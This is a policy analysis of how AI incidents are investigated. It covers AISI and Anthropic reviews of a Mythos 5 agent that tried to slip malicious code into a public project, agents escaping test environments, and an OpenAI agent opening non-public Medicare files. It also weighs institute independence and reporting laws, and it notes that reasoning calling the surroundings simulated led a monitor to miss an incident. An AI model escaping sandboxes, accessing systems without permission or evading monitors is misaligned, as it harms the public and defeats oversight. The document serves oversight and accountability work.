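Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 behaved worst and that newer models did much better in the tests, but they disagree about why the newer models improved. Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI says it can't rule out that the newer models had recognised that they were being tested. Anthropic has an interest in its own explanation, but it also has evidence that AISI lacks. In September it reported that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. This makes its explanation plausible but doesn't show how much of the improvement came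 from training.

The two studies, which Kumari calls a "joint review", were separate, but the teams worked closely together, exchanged findings as they went and read the same transcripts. AISI also ran its experiments on its own version of Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic created, and used Opus 5, one of the models under test, both to run the simulations and to classify the results. The agreement between the two studies is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if the teams had worked independently. Reclassifying a sample of the transcripts with another developer's model would be an easy way to check whether using Opus 5 affected the classifications.

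The developer's first account of an incident can be wrong even when it is honest. In July Anthropic described its own three incidents as closer to operational failures, because its models had kept saying that they were in a simulation. After rerun experiments, it withdrew that explanation and said that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what a model believed from the model's own statements. Those statements can mislead automated tools too. Anthropic found that software that monitors a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 software-library incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. An investigator who uses AI to search thousands of transcripts could miss incidents for the same reason.

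### What a rerun can establish about cause

Reruns are good evidence about cause, and much better than guessing from the transcript. AISI used them well when it removed the misleading word "personas" from the summary. Mythos 5 still attacked, so the attack didn't depend on that word.

But the rate depends heavily on how the replica is built. Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of AISI's simulated challenges, and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. When Anthropic tested the same two models in September on a challenge that had no permitted solution, both took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time. The two tests count different things, so both figures could be right. But an investigator who had run only one of the tests might have reached quite a different view of the newer models.

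The simulation can also affect the result. Mythos 5 said that its targets were simulated, which was false during the incident but true during the reruns, so a model's doubts about whether its surroundings are real can't count against it in the same way in a rerun. This is a small problem for the main findings of Järviniemi and colleagues, who found that Mythos 5 considered whether the replies to its commands were simulated in only 9% of the runs they checked. The problem will probably grow, since the rate of such reasoning rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to Astra. Even with excellent records of an incident, future investigators may not have a replica that the model treats as real.

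Some causes can be identified without an experiment. The agents couldn't have contacted the maintainer without an internet connection, whatever they believed. Measuring the effect of AISI's faulty task instructions does require an experiment, because agents attacked both with and without them. Running the same challenge many times with correct and incorrect instructions would show how much difference the mistake made. The October study doesn't include this comparison because it covers only how the model's alignment contributed.

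AISI also couldn't establish why Mythos 5 reasons as it does. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the model for conclusions that let it complete tasks, but say their evidence is indirect because they lack information about the training. Anthropic has that information, reviewed it for its September analysis, and didn't find a single root cause. It found examples of biased reasoning in the training records, but they didn't become more common as training went on.

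Anthropic also studied the internal activity of its models, which AISI's published experiments did not. The results only "weakly" suggested that Mythos 5's statements sometimes differed from its internal state, so for now an investigator would probably gain more from the training records than from the model's weights. AISI reached its main conclusions without either, but it needed the logs, the right versions of the models with their cyber filters off, and the models' full reasoning.

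### When somebody else has the records

The July case is much less informative about how AISI would investigate a company. AISI ran the evaluation and could read every transcript as soon as it received the alert. It knew how it had configured the network and could ask its own staff. Järviniemi and colleagues had to negotiate with AISI over unredacted transcripts, but AISI was the side that held the evidence. They agreed that a few researchers from each side could read everything, while a larger group saw redacted versions.

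AISI depended on developers for access to the models. It could rerun Mythos 5 itself, whereas the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face break-in couldn't run the main model in their case. Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI this access voluntarily, and Anthropic refused it for its newest model that autumn. Anthropic had a reason to help with the July inquiry, since AISI had already accepted part of the blame. A developer whose own staff had ignored a warning would have more to lose by helping.

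Because AISI had all the evidence, outsiders also have to trust that its search of the 122 runs was complete. In August AISI said it intended METR to carry out an independent review, and that they were still working out the scope. By October it was giving METR the transcripts and other access. The review does not appear to have come out yet, and AISI's two accounts don't give its final scope. A review that covered only the model's behaviour would largely repeat what AISI and Anthropic have done. The review would add more if METR searched the runs for actions AISI had missed and asked staff why the internet had stayed open.

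METR has a separate agreement to investigate Anthropic's four other incidents. The investigation will initially last eight weeks, but METR and Anthropic can extend it. METR may read transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. AISI could reasonably offer the same terms.

CAISI's ability is much harder to judge, because the administration no longer lets it publish its model assessments and any similar work it has done may not be public. The British study, which had six authors, used more than 5,000 simulated runs and came out twelve weeks after the incident, gives some idea of what such work takes. CAISI could probably find six suitable people, but they would be a large part of its staff of a few dozen. Both developers would also have to give them the same access to models and reasoning that AISI had.

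## Are the institutes independent enough?

An investigator has to be able to blame whoever was at fault. For an AI safety institute, that could be the developer that lets it test models, the government that pays its staff, or the institute itself. No public evidence shows that AISI or CAISI has softened a finding to please a developer, so the worry about developers' influence is based mostly on how the institutes work with them. The evidence of government interference is much stronger, at least for CAISI.

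### Four conflicts with developers

Self-review is probably the most serious conflict of interest, and the institutes have already come close to it. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was well behind the best American models at cyber-attacks, but that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting them. According to a letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna to the commerce secretary (Khanna, 2026), Kimi K3 got out of a test environment and onto the open internet in August.

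Anyone investigating that escape would want to know whether the July tests could have predicted it. The institutes could fairly reply that their assessment was preliminary, and that it measured how well the model attacks when told to, not whether it leaves a test unprompted. That may be a good answer, but if the institutes led the investigation, they would be judging their own answer.

The institutes also depend on access that a developer can withdraw. Anthropic reportedly refused to give AISI its newest model in the autumn. The refusal seems to have had more to do with Trump's request than with anything AISI had written, but it showed how quickly access can end. METR admitted that this kind of dependence influenced some judgement calls in the Hugging Face review, which is the best evidence that it affects what people write. Neither institute has reported a similar effect on its own work,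 though both have reason to feel the same pressure.

CAISI needs developers' political support as well. When the White House restricted CAISI's work in June, OpenAI talked to administration officials about preserving CAISI's power, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. OpenAI may simply think CAISI is good at its job, but it would still be awkward for CAISI to publish a damning report about one of its most useful defenders.

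Both institutes also help developers improve their products. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported that the two companies had made "concrete security improvements" as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations with AISI. NIST presents this as a success, and it probably was one, but someone who helped design a repair has a reason to hope that a later failure had another cause. That person is partly responsible for the product, so they have more at stake than an evaluator who missed a fault and can say that no test covers everything.

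This kind of help is central to the mission of CAISI, which NIST describes as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. Neither institute has publicly investigated a developer, so the lack of any known case in which such help distorted an investigation isn't very reassuring.

Finally, people move between the institutes and the companies. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI before joining CAISI, and Collin Burns had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before his four days as director. This movement will probably increase. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, told a House hearing in July that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports. He pointed out that they could easily earn more in the private sector.

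An institute employee on a two-year term might be investigating their next employer. This is not known to have changed a finding. A ban on hiring from developers would do more harm than good, because former employees know what a developer's internal records look like and can tell which ones are missing.

### When a tested safeguard fails

Suppose a developer asks an institute to test a filter meant to stop its chatbot from helping with cyber-attacks. Five testers spend two weeks on it and find three ways to bypass it. The developer makes a fix for each, but the institute has time to retest only two. The institute tells the developer that any remaining weaknesses look hard to exploit.

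The developer releases the chatbot. Four months later, a criminal splits a request across dozens of harmless-looking conversations, gets the help the filter should have blocked, and shuts down a hospital's computers. Two patients die after their treatment is delayed.

An investigator would have to ask at least ten questions. An asterisk marks those about the institute's own test:

1. How did the criminal get past the filter, and would the attack have worked without the chatbot?
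2. Did the developer release the same version of the filter that the institute had tested?
3. Did the testers try spreading a request over several conversations, and if not, why not?*
4. Did they have enough time and access, and did they ask for more?*
5. Why did the institute retest only two of the three repairs?*
6. What did the institute tell the developer about the remaining risk, including in meetings and on the phone?*
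7. How far did the developer rely on that advice when it decided to release the chatbot?
8. Did the developer's monitoring notice the criminal's account, and what did staff do about it?
9. Why was the attacker able to shut down so much of the hospital's network?
10. Did anyone in government press the institute to finish early?*

Half of the questions are about the institute's test, and the seventh is indirectly about it. On the seventh, the developer will want to say that it relied heavily on the institute's advice, and the institute will want to say that it never promised the filter was safe. The institute can't settle that dispute fairly because it is a party to it.

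The third question is more dangerous because the institute and the developer want the same answer. Both would look better if the criminal had used a method that nobody could have foreseen. If the institute's report said so, the developer would have no reason to object, and the hospital probably wouldn't know enough to. An outside investigator could test the claim by giving the original model and filter to several new teams who hadn't heard how the attack worked, with two weeks for each team. If four out of five teams found the method, the institute's testers should probably have found it too.

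Something a little like this happened in June 2026, although it began with research rather than an attack. Amazon researchers found that Fable 5, a model Anthropic had already released, could do something that alarmed the White House, and the government quickly forced restrictions on it. In PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, the journalist Amrith Ramkumar said that many cybersecurity experts who had seen the researchers' report thought the government had overreacted, since other models could do some of the same things.

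Transformer found that CAISI had apparently tested the model only days before it went offline. An inquiry into whether the government had acted too late, or without enough reason, would have needed CAISI's results and an explanation of how CAISI interpreted them, so CAISI could hardly have led it.

### What the remedies would fix

Recusal would keep staff with a conflict of interest out of a case. In the hospital example, the five testers would give evidence but not investigate, and the institute would also exclude anyone who had recently worked for the developer. Recusal works fairly well for conflicts that arise when people move between jobs, provided the institute also checks whether investigators are negotiating to join the developer. It works much less well against self-review, because the remaining investigators would share a director and a reputation with the testers.

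A separate investigation unit within the institute would go further. It could have its own head and budget, and its staff would do no testing and give developers no advice on repairs, so they would have less of their own work to defend. But a developer that disliked the unit's report could retaliate by withholding its next model from the institute's testers. That risk could give the institute's director a reason to press the unit to soften its report.

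An outside reviewer could take over all the questions with an asterisk. AISI has already chosen this remedy for its own July incident and given METR the records. It works only if the reviewer gets all the records and had no part in the original test, which can be hard to arrange. AISI and CAISI can't always review each other, because they tested Kimi K3 together and worked together on OpenAI's and Anthropic's security. A private reviewer is less likely to have taken part in the test, but may depend on the same developers for access to their models.

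Publishing the testing agreements would let outsiders see the conflicts, though it wouldn't remove them. Readers could find out how long the testers had, whether the institute advised on fixes, and whether the developer could object to a finding before it was published. Some details would have to stay secret, but usually not these three.

The United States has been moving in the opposite direction. In May 2026 the Commerce Department took down a notice of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. White House officials had told CAISI to remove it while they completed an executive order on AI, Hindustan Times reported. Trump signed the order on 2 June. It asks developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model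 Oversight*.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the administration finalised the framework for those tests in August but didn't publish it. In November the administration refused to produce key documents about the framework, despite having agreed in September how it would respond to a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders would therefore have little information to help them check what a tester had promised a developer.

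With a legal right of access, an institute could get the logs of the hospital attack even if the developer had disliked its last report. But if the right covered only investigations, the developer could still withhold its next unreleased model from the institute's testers. A separate board with no testing programme wouldn't face that threat, but an institute that both tests and investigates would. A right of access also wouldn't solve the problem of self-review, because the institute could read all the developer's files and still misjudge its own test.

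| Remedy | Self-review | Dependence on access | Joint work on safeguards | Staff who change sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recusal | Reduces | Leaves | Reduces | Mostly removes |
| Separate unit inside the institute | Reduces | Leaves | Reduces | Leaves |
| Outside reviewer | Removes, with full records | Leaves | Removes, if the reviewer did no such work | Reduces |
| Published testing agreements | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals | Leaves |
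| Legal right of access | Leaves | Removes for investigations | Leaves | Leaves |

The most practical combination of safeguards is probably recusal, a legal right of access, and an outside reviewer for every question about the institute's own work. With those safeguards, an institute could reasonably investigate a developer whose model it had never tested or helped to repair. If it had tested the model, the investigation could depend so heavily on the outside reviewer that the reviewer might as well lead it.

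### The White House and CAISI

None of these remedies would protect an institute from its own government, which can easily weaken it. In 2026, without a vote in Congress, the US government replaced CAISI's director, stopped most of its publications and, according to former officials, changed whom its staff answer to.

Accounts of why Burns lost the job differ. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a legal battle with the administration over military uses of its models. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a Commerce Department official who said the department had decided to go in a different direction, and sources who said Burns was still going through onboarding when it chose Fall.

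If the Post is right, the White House was reacting to a real type of conflict of interest, because Burns had been at Anthropic since December 2024. Recusal from cases involving Anthropic would have dealt with most of it, so removing him altogether suggests that the quarrel with the company mattered more. Even by the department's account, officials could replace the head of the institute within days, and any later director thinking of criticising the government would know that.

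Fall's departure in July is weaker evidence. Khanna's letter cites public reporting that the White House forced out both men, but Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* reported only that Fall had resigned and that the department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over temporarily and was still doing both jobs in November.

In June, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the new executive order, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, whose report Hindustan Times carried. Some officials thought that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over model testing. The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and let the NSA's director decide when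 to share the results with developers and researchers.

Those details of the order come from a letter that Senator Ted Budd sent to Cairncross and Kratsios on 30 June. Budd is a Republican, like Trump, but he shares the complaint about secrecy. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he asked them to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible and wrote that its experts had become a "trusted resource" for leading AI companies.

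The halt wasn't complete, but the two assessments CAISI still published were both of Chinese competitors' models. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out on 23 July, and it also assessed GLM-5.2, which hadn't been released when the halt began. The written findings on Kimi K3 give only average results for the best American models and don't name them. CAISI's work on Chinese models may also have narrowed, since Khanna cites a report that it had stopped publishing its findings on censorship and propaganda in them.

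Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of what an American model can attack would help attackers. But whatever the reason, if CAISI can publish the weaknesses of a Chinese model and not those of an American one, it would have trouble releasing a report on a break-in by OpenAI's or Anthropic's agents.

More recently, CAISI's staff were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former officials cited in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The article doesn't name the office, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISI. The office may be Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, though the article doesn't confirm this. According to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), that body has no statutory authority of its own.

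The claim needs better evidence than two unnamed sources. If it is true, the informality is worse for an investigator than the closeness. A phone call from someone who isn't officially in charge may leave no record, whereas a formal order to delay a report leaves a document that Congress can request and a court can examine. Staff may also start to anticipate what the caller would like without being asked.

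### Influence and money

The Associated Press reports the argument that being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more funding. This is a serious argument, because CAISI's distance from power has not served it well. In the June dispute over Anthropic's models, the people who influenced the decision were those who had access to the president. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations seemed to have had little influence.

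CAISI also has some support inside the White House. At the July hearing, Kratsios agreed that it "can certainly benefit from more resources". But by then, CAISI's appropriation had stayed the same for three fiscal years.

But influence is much more useful to an adviser than to an investigator. An adviser wants officials to listen before they make a decision, while an investigator may have to explain afterwards that the decision was wrong. The government restricted Anthropic's models in June and lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks. Transformer reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was one of two officials who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. If one of those models had then caused a serious incident, an investigator would have had to ask whether Wiles and her colleagues had restored access too soon. CAISI would have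 been poorly placed to ask that question if its staff reported to the White House.

Closeness to the government could also affect which incidents an institute investigates. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. An investigator that took its priorities from that administration might investigate a break-in at a defence contractor but not a chatbot that had harmed its users.

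### AISI, and how far the law can help

AISI is also close to its government. It is part of the civil service, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director in September 2025. Yet AISI disclosed its July failure within about a week and listed its own mistakes among the causes. In the same month, it released cyber test results for two openly available models, while CAISI said little about American ones.

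So an institute can sit inside a government and still publish bad news about itself. The British example is weaker evidence that it can publish bad news about ministers. The July incident embarrassed AISI's own staff, and it would have been hard to hide anyway because the agents had contacted members of the public. Nobody yet knows whether AISI could publish a finding that the prime minister's office had rushed a test, and its move into that part of government makes the question more pressing. Leung's two jobs would be a particular problem if she had advised on the policy at fault, though there's no sign that this has happened.

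In the United States, the AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI into law. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in June. According to Transformer, it would give CAISI some protection from political pressure and from an administration that wanted to abolish it. Neither Transformer nor FedScoop mentions any limit on firing the director, so the bill might not protect the director's job.

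Lawmakers have also discussed moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, whose main task is to promote economic growth, and into the departments responsible for energy, diplomacy or defence. Each of these has its own interests. The Pentagon, for example, uses AI models and has fought with Anthropic over the terms, so it would be a poor choice to house an impartial investigator of the company. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an independent, industry-led body to oversee advanced AI, NDTV reported in July. Such a body might be harder for the White House to control, but developers would have more influence over it.

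Stronger legal protection helps, but it may not stop an administration from removing board members. NTSB members have such protection, yet the Trump administration removed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, according to Local 10, a Florida television station. A new AI board with the same statutory wording could lose a member the same way.

Having several members helps protect an agency's independence. The NTSB kept investigating crashes after Brown had gone because it still had other members and a permanent staff who do most of the work. A president who wanted to change its conclusions would have to publicly replace several members, some of them from the other party. CAISI has one director, and since July it has had only an acting one.

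## What legal powers would the institutes need?

Even if an institute's leaders had secure jobs, its investigators would still need a way to get evidence. After most incidents the evidence is on the developer's computers, and the people who can explain it work for the developer. A safety investigator has to hear about the incident quickly, stop anyone from deleting records, obtain those records and the model, interview staff, protect what they say, and publish the findings. AISI and CAISI can do much of this if the developer agrees, but neither can force a developer to cooperate.

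The EU has given much stronger powers to its AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Under the EU's AI Act, the office supervises companies that supply general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Article numbers in the table refer to that Act.

| Power | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| To receive notice of an incident | Only if the developer chooses | Only if the developer chooses | Yes, for serious incidents involving the most powerful models (Article 55) |
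| To have evidence preserved | No | No | No express power, but developers must document serious incidents (Article 55) |
| To obtain records | By consent | By consent | Yes (Article 91) |
| To test the model | By agreement | By agreement | Yes (Article 92) |
| To interview staff | By consent | By consent | No express power |
| To protect testimony | No special protection | No special protection | Confidentiality (Article 78) and protection for whistleblowers (Article 87), but no bar on using evidence for enforcement |
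| To publish findings | Publishes its own research | Mostly halted by the White House since June 2026 | No duty to publish incident findings |

CAISI's agreements give it somewhat more access than the table suggests. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 notice that the Commerce Department later took down, says that CAISI can assess models after release as well as before. Developers also often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. A cooperative developer could therefore probably let CAISI rerun an incident without a new agreement. But the notice mentions no duty to report incidents, keep logs or make staff available.

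### What the EU AI Office can demand

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model if that information isn't enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or if the Office wants to investigate a large-scale risk. It can bring in independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

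Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20bn, the maximum would be €600m. The Commission has only had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, so there is little experience of how well enforcement works.

An investigator would want the Act's powers over records and models, but the Act is less useful for many of the incidents of 2026. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The agent in AISI's July tests tried to slip malicious code into a public project and failed, so that incident probably wouldn't count. Article 2 also excludes research,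 testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could dispute whether that exclusion covers an agent that was supposed to stay in a laboratory test but got onto the internet.

The Act doesn't expressly let the Office question individual employees either. It can send a company written questions about an alert that staff dismissed, but the company's lawyers can write the answers, and an investigator would learn more from interviewing the engineer who was on call.

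The larger difficulty is that the AI Office enforces the Act. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Nothing in the Act stops it from using an incident report as the starting point for a fine. The wording of the Office's access powers is therefore a good precedent, but an enforcer is a poor choice to hold those powers if the purpose is to get people to speak freely.

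### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the incident and 10 to 40 days after finding out.

Under voluntary agreements, an institute would have learned of the incident when OpenAI decided to tell it, which could have been in August, in September or never. It could then have asked for the agent's transcript and the version of the model involved. If OpenAI had refused, the institute could only have complained.

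A reporting duty would have fixed the date more firmly. Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives provide realistic deadlines. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) allows 72 hours after a developer has good reason to believe that a "critical safety incident" has occurred. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) allows up to seven days after the developer knows, or reasonably believes, that something reportable has happened. The U.S. government would have heard between 7 and 37 days before Australia actually did under the first deadline, and between 3 and 33 days before under the second.

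Neither deadline would have shortened the first six to eleven weeks, because both begin when the developer discovers the incident. A company that never searches its old transcripts therefore doesn't have to report any incidents they contain. A useful law would also require developers to look for incidents, perhaps by searching a set share of agent runs each month and much more widely after a serious incident.

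The two bills also differ on whether this incident would qualify. The AI Incident Reporting Act covers a model that tries to get "unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges", which sounds like the Medicare case. It exempts behaviour that appears only because an evaluation was designed to provoke it, provided the model isn't in public use and wouldn't behave similarly if it were. The FRONTIER Act covers "loss of control" of a model but doesn't define the term. *Congress moves at tech pace* takes it to include any escape from a test environment and urges the sponsors to make that explicit.

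A reporting duty alone would have given an institute little to investigate with. The FRONTIER Act requires the report to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, and leaves further details to later regulations. The institute would have known that an agent had opened some files in June. It might not have known which files, what instructions the agent had, or whether an alert had gone off at the time, and it couldn't have demanded answers.

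Neither bill expressly provides for telling the victim. The AI Incident Reporting Act lets the commerce secretary share reports with other agencies, but its definition of an agency comes from American administrative law and doesn't mention foreign governments. The US government could have known about the files for a month before the Australian government did.

With full investigative powers, the institute could have ordered OpenAI to preserve all the evidence on the day it received the report. It could have obtained the transcripts of that run and neighbouring ones, the monitoring records from June and a copy of the model. It could also have asked employees why nobody noticed in June and what happened between the discovery in August and the call to Australia. It would have needed the portal's logs to find out whether anyone else had used the same weakness. Those belong to the Australian government,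 and a British or American institute couldn't compel it to hand them over. The governments would need an agreement to exchange evidence, preferably signed before the next incident.

With full powers, an investigator might also have found the Medicare incident a little sooner. The agent opened the Medicare files on 18 June, but OpenAI limited METR's review of the Hugging Face break-in to events from 26 June onwards. An investigator who could choose the dates would have had good reason to start in late May, when OpenAI's staff saw an agent reach the internet improperly. A search of all runs since then would have included 18 June. The inquiry couldn't have begun before late July, so it might have beaten OpenAI's own discovery by only a few weeks, if at all.

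### American bills on CAISI and incident reports

The Trump administration's testing framework doesn't fill these gaps. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the version officials presented to companies in August had no process for reporting real-world incidents publicly. Congress hadn't passed a law on what counts as an incident, who must report it or who should investigate. Several bills would change part of this, and Britain has a bill of its own.

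| Proposal | Reports to an institute | Access for an institute | Power to investigate | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | None known | No compulsory access known | None known | Cleared committee in June; no House vote reported |
| Great American AI Act | Yes, to CAISI | Indirect, through auditors it would license | No general power | Draft; its core became the FRONTIER Act |
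| FRONTIER Act | No, to a new under secretary | None | None | In committee; being rewritten |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | No, to the commerce secretary | None for CAISI itself | The secretary's, to check compliance | Introduced; no vote reported |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not in the January version | None in that version | Government has promised "review" of serious AI incidents | Not reported as law |

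The stated purpose of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, 2026) is to establish a centre that keeps the United States ahead in researching, developing and evaluating AI. The bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's main sponsor, Jay Obernolte, also proposed raising CAISI's annual funding from $20m to $100m, but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know what CAISI would need, according to FedScoop.

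It is still worth establishing an institute in statute. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June, which leaves statute as about the only way Congress can make an agency last. But even an institute established by law can investigate only when invited if it has no right to evidence. The bill was also far from becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September.

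The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published in draft in June, would have changed CAISI much more. The draft included $100m a year for CAISI until 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Developers would have reported accidents to CAISI, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. CAISI would also have left NIST and become a kind of regulator, writing rules and licensing private auditors.

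Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thinks this would be a valuable way to build expertise inside the federal government before a crisis requires it. He also points out that CAISI could penalise a developer that hired no auditor or kept the auditor from its records, but it isn't clear what would happen to one that let the auditor in and ignored the advice. CAISI would also have written the rules and approved the auditors, so if it investigated an accident, it would have more of its own work to defend.

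The FRONTIER Act, the version that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, moved the reports from CAISI to a new under secretary and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. It has the strongest right of access in any of these bills, but gives it to private organisations. The largest developers would have to let a licensed "independent verification organization" see unredacted records and systems and talk to their staff. These developers could impose only narrow security rules.

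The bill gives those organisations a strong reason to investigate incidents badly, although they would be convenient investigators because they would already be inside the company. The under secretary would have to revoke an organisation's licence if a model it verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risks, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer then failed to make. An organisation that investigated such a failure and found that it had missed the cause would be producing evidence for revoking its own licence.

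The FRONTIER Act would also keep most findings from the public. From 2028, the under secretary would send Congress an annual report with anonymised, aggregated data on the incidents reviewed. The report would show trends, but an engineer at another company couldn't learn from it how a particular agent had escaped.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require much more information from developers. Their reports would have to include any known safeguard failure or other cause, with updates as they learned more. The bill also covers some near misses, in which serious harm was likely and something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it, such as "the conduct of a third party". The programmer who rejected the malicious code from AISI's test in July is a good example, though the bill would cover that incident only if somebody decided that the attack could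 have seriously endangered the public or national security.

Moran's bill would allow subpoenas only to check whether a developer has complied with the reporting rules. In the Medicare case, the commerce secretary could have demanded emails and alerts to establish when OpenAI knew, and these would have included some of the evidence a safety investigator wants. The secretary couldn't have demanded the model for a rerun, because a rerun shows why the agent acted, not when the company found out. Interviews would probably be tense, because the secretary could also fine a late reporter up to $2m, with each further day counting as a separate offence.

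The bill does protect the reports themselves. Courts couldn't admit a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, and governments couldn't use the information to regulate or punish the developer except for breaking the reporting rules. Anyone could still hold the developer liable using evidence obtained independently. This is a sensible arrangement and the most useful part of the bill for a safety investigator. The protection would also have to cover interviews with engineers during an investigation, which aren't part of a report.

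By December 2026, these bills had little time left to pass. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* lists Moran's bill as "introduced", and the FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline, but not the full text, of a new version that would preserve stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and that Obernolte hadn't agreed to it.

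Moran also helps lead a new House caucus that plans to use its members' contacts in industry and government to assess the causes of AI incidents. That may help Congress react faster, but a caucus can't compel evidence. The ROOT CAUSE Act, introduced in November, would create a separate investigator inside CISA.

Other proposals also stop at reporting. H.R. 9333 would have NIST run a voluntary programme for collecting reports of AI flaws and failures, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes a Senate bill that would write CAISI into law and focuses on voluntary standards and testing.

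### How incident reports might reach AISI

In Britain, AISI still hears about incidents mainly from developers. An energy company or a hospital may know about an incident in its own systems before the developer does, but Narayan's March 2026 answer, published by Parallel Parliament, described no way for either to report it to AISI.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could provide a legal route for incident information to reach AISI. The bill would let companies, their regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre share information through set channels. PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, told the committee examining the bill that none of those channels led to AISI. It proposed requiring the national team that receives cyber-incident reports to send AISI, within 72 hours, the technical details of any incident that materially involved autonomous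 or adaptive AI.

PauseAI UK also wanted to change which incidents companies report. The criteria it criticised measure a disruption's effects, such as how many people it affects and for how long. Suppose the same kind of agent makes the same strange mistake at a water company and a rail operator, and staff catch it within ten minutes both times. Both incidents may be too small to report, so nobody learns that they have the same cause. The proposal would make a new kind of AI failure count towards an incident's significance, even if someone prevented the harm.

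This amendment is sensible and would add little burden, but it depends on the victim knowing that an AI system was involved. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had found evidence that its own agents might be responsible. A British company in the same position might have reported an attack by an ordinary hacker, in which case AISI would not have been notified. The bill would therefore also need to require developers to report incidents. PauseAI UK describes the bill as focused on private infrastructure, so a British counterpart of the Medicare portal might not be covered.

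*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that the government had since widened the information companies must consider when deciding whether to report an incident. Ministers were separately exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. Their October promise to have serious AI incidents "properly reviewed" doesn't settle whether AISI would review them, or whether the reviewer could demand a developer's records.

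### Whether compulsion would cost the institutes their access

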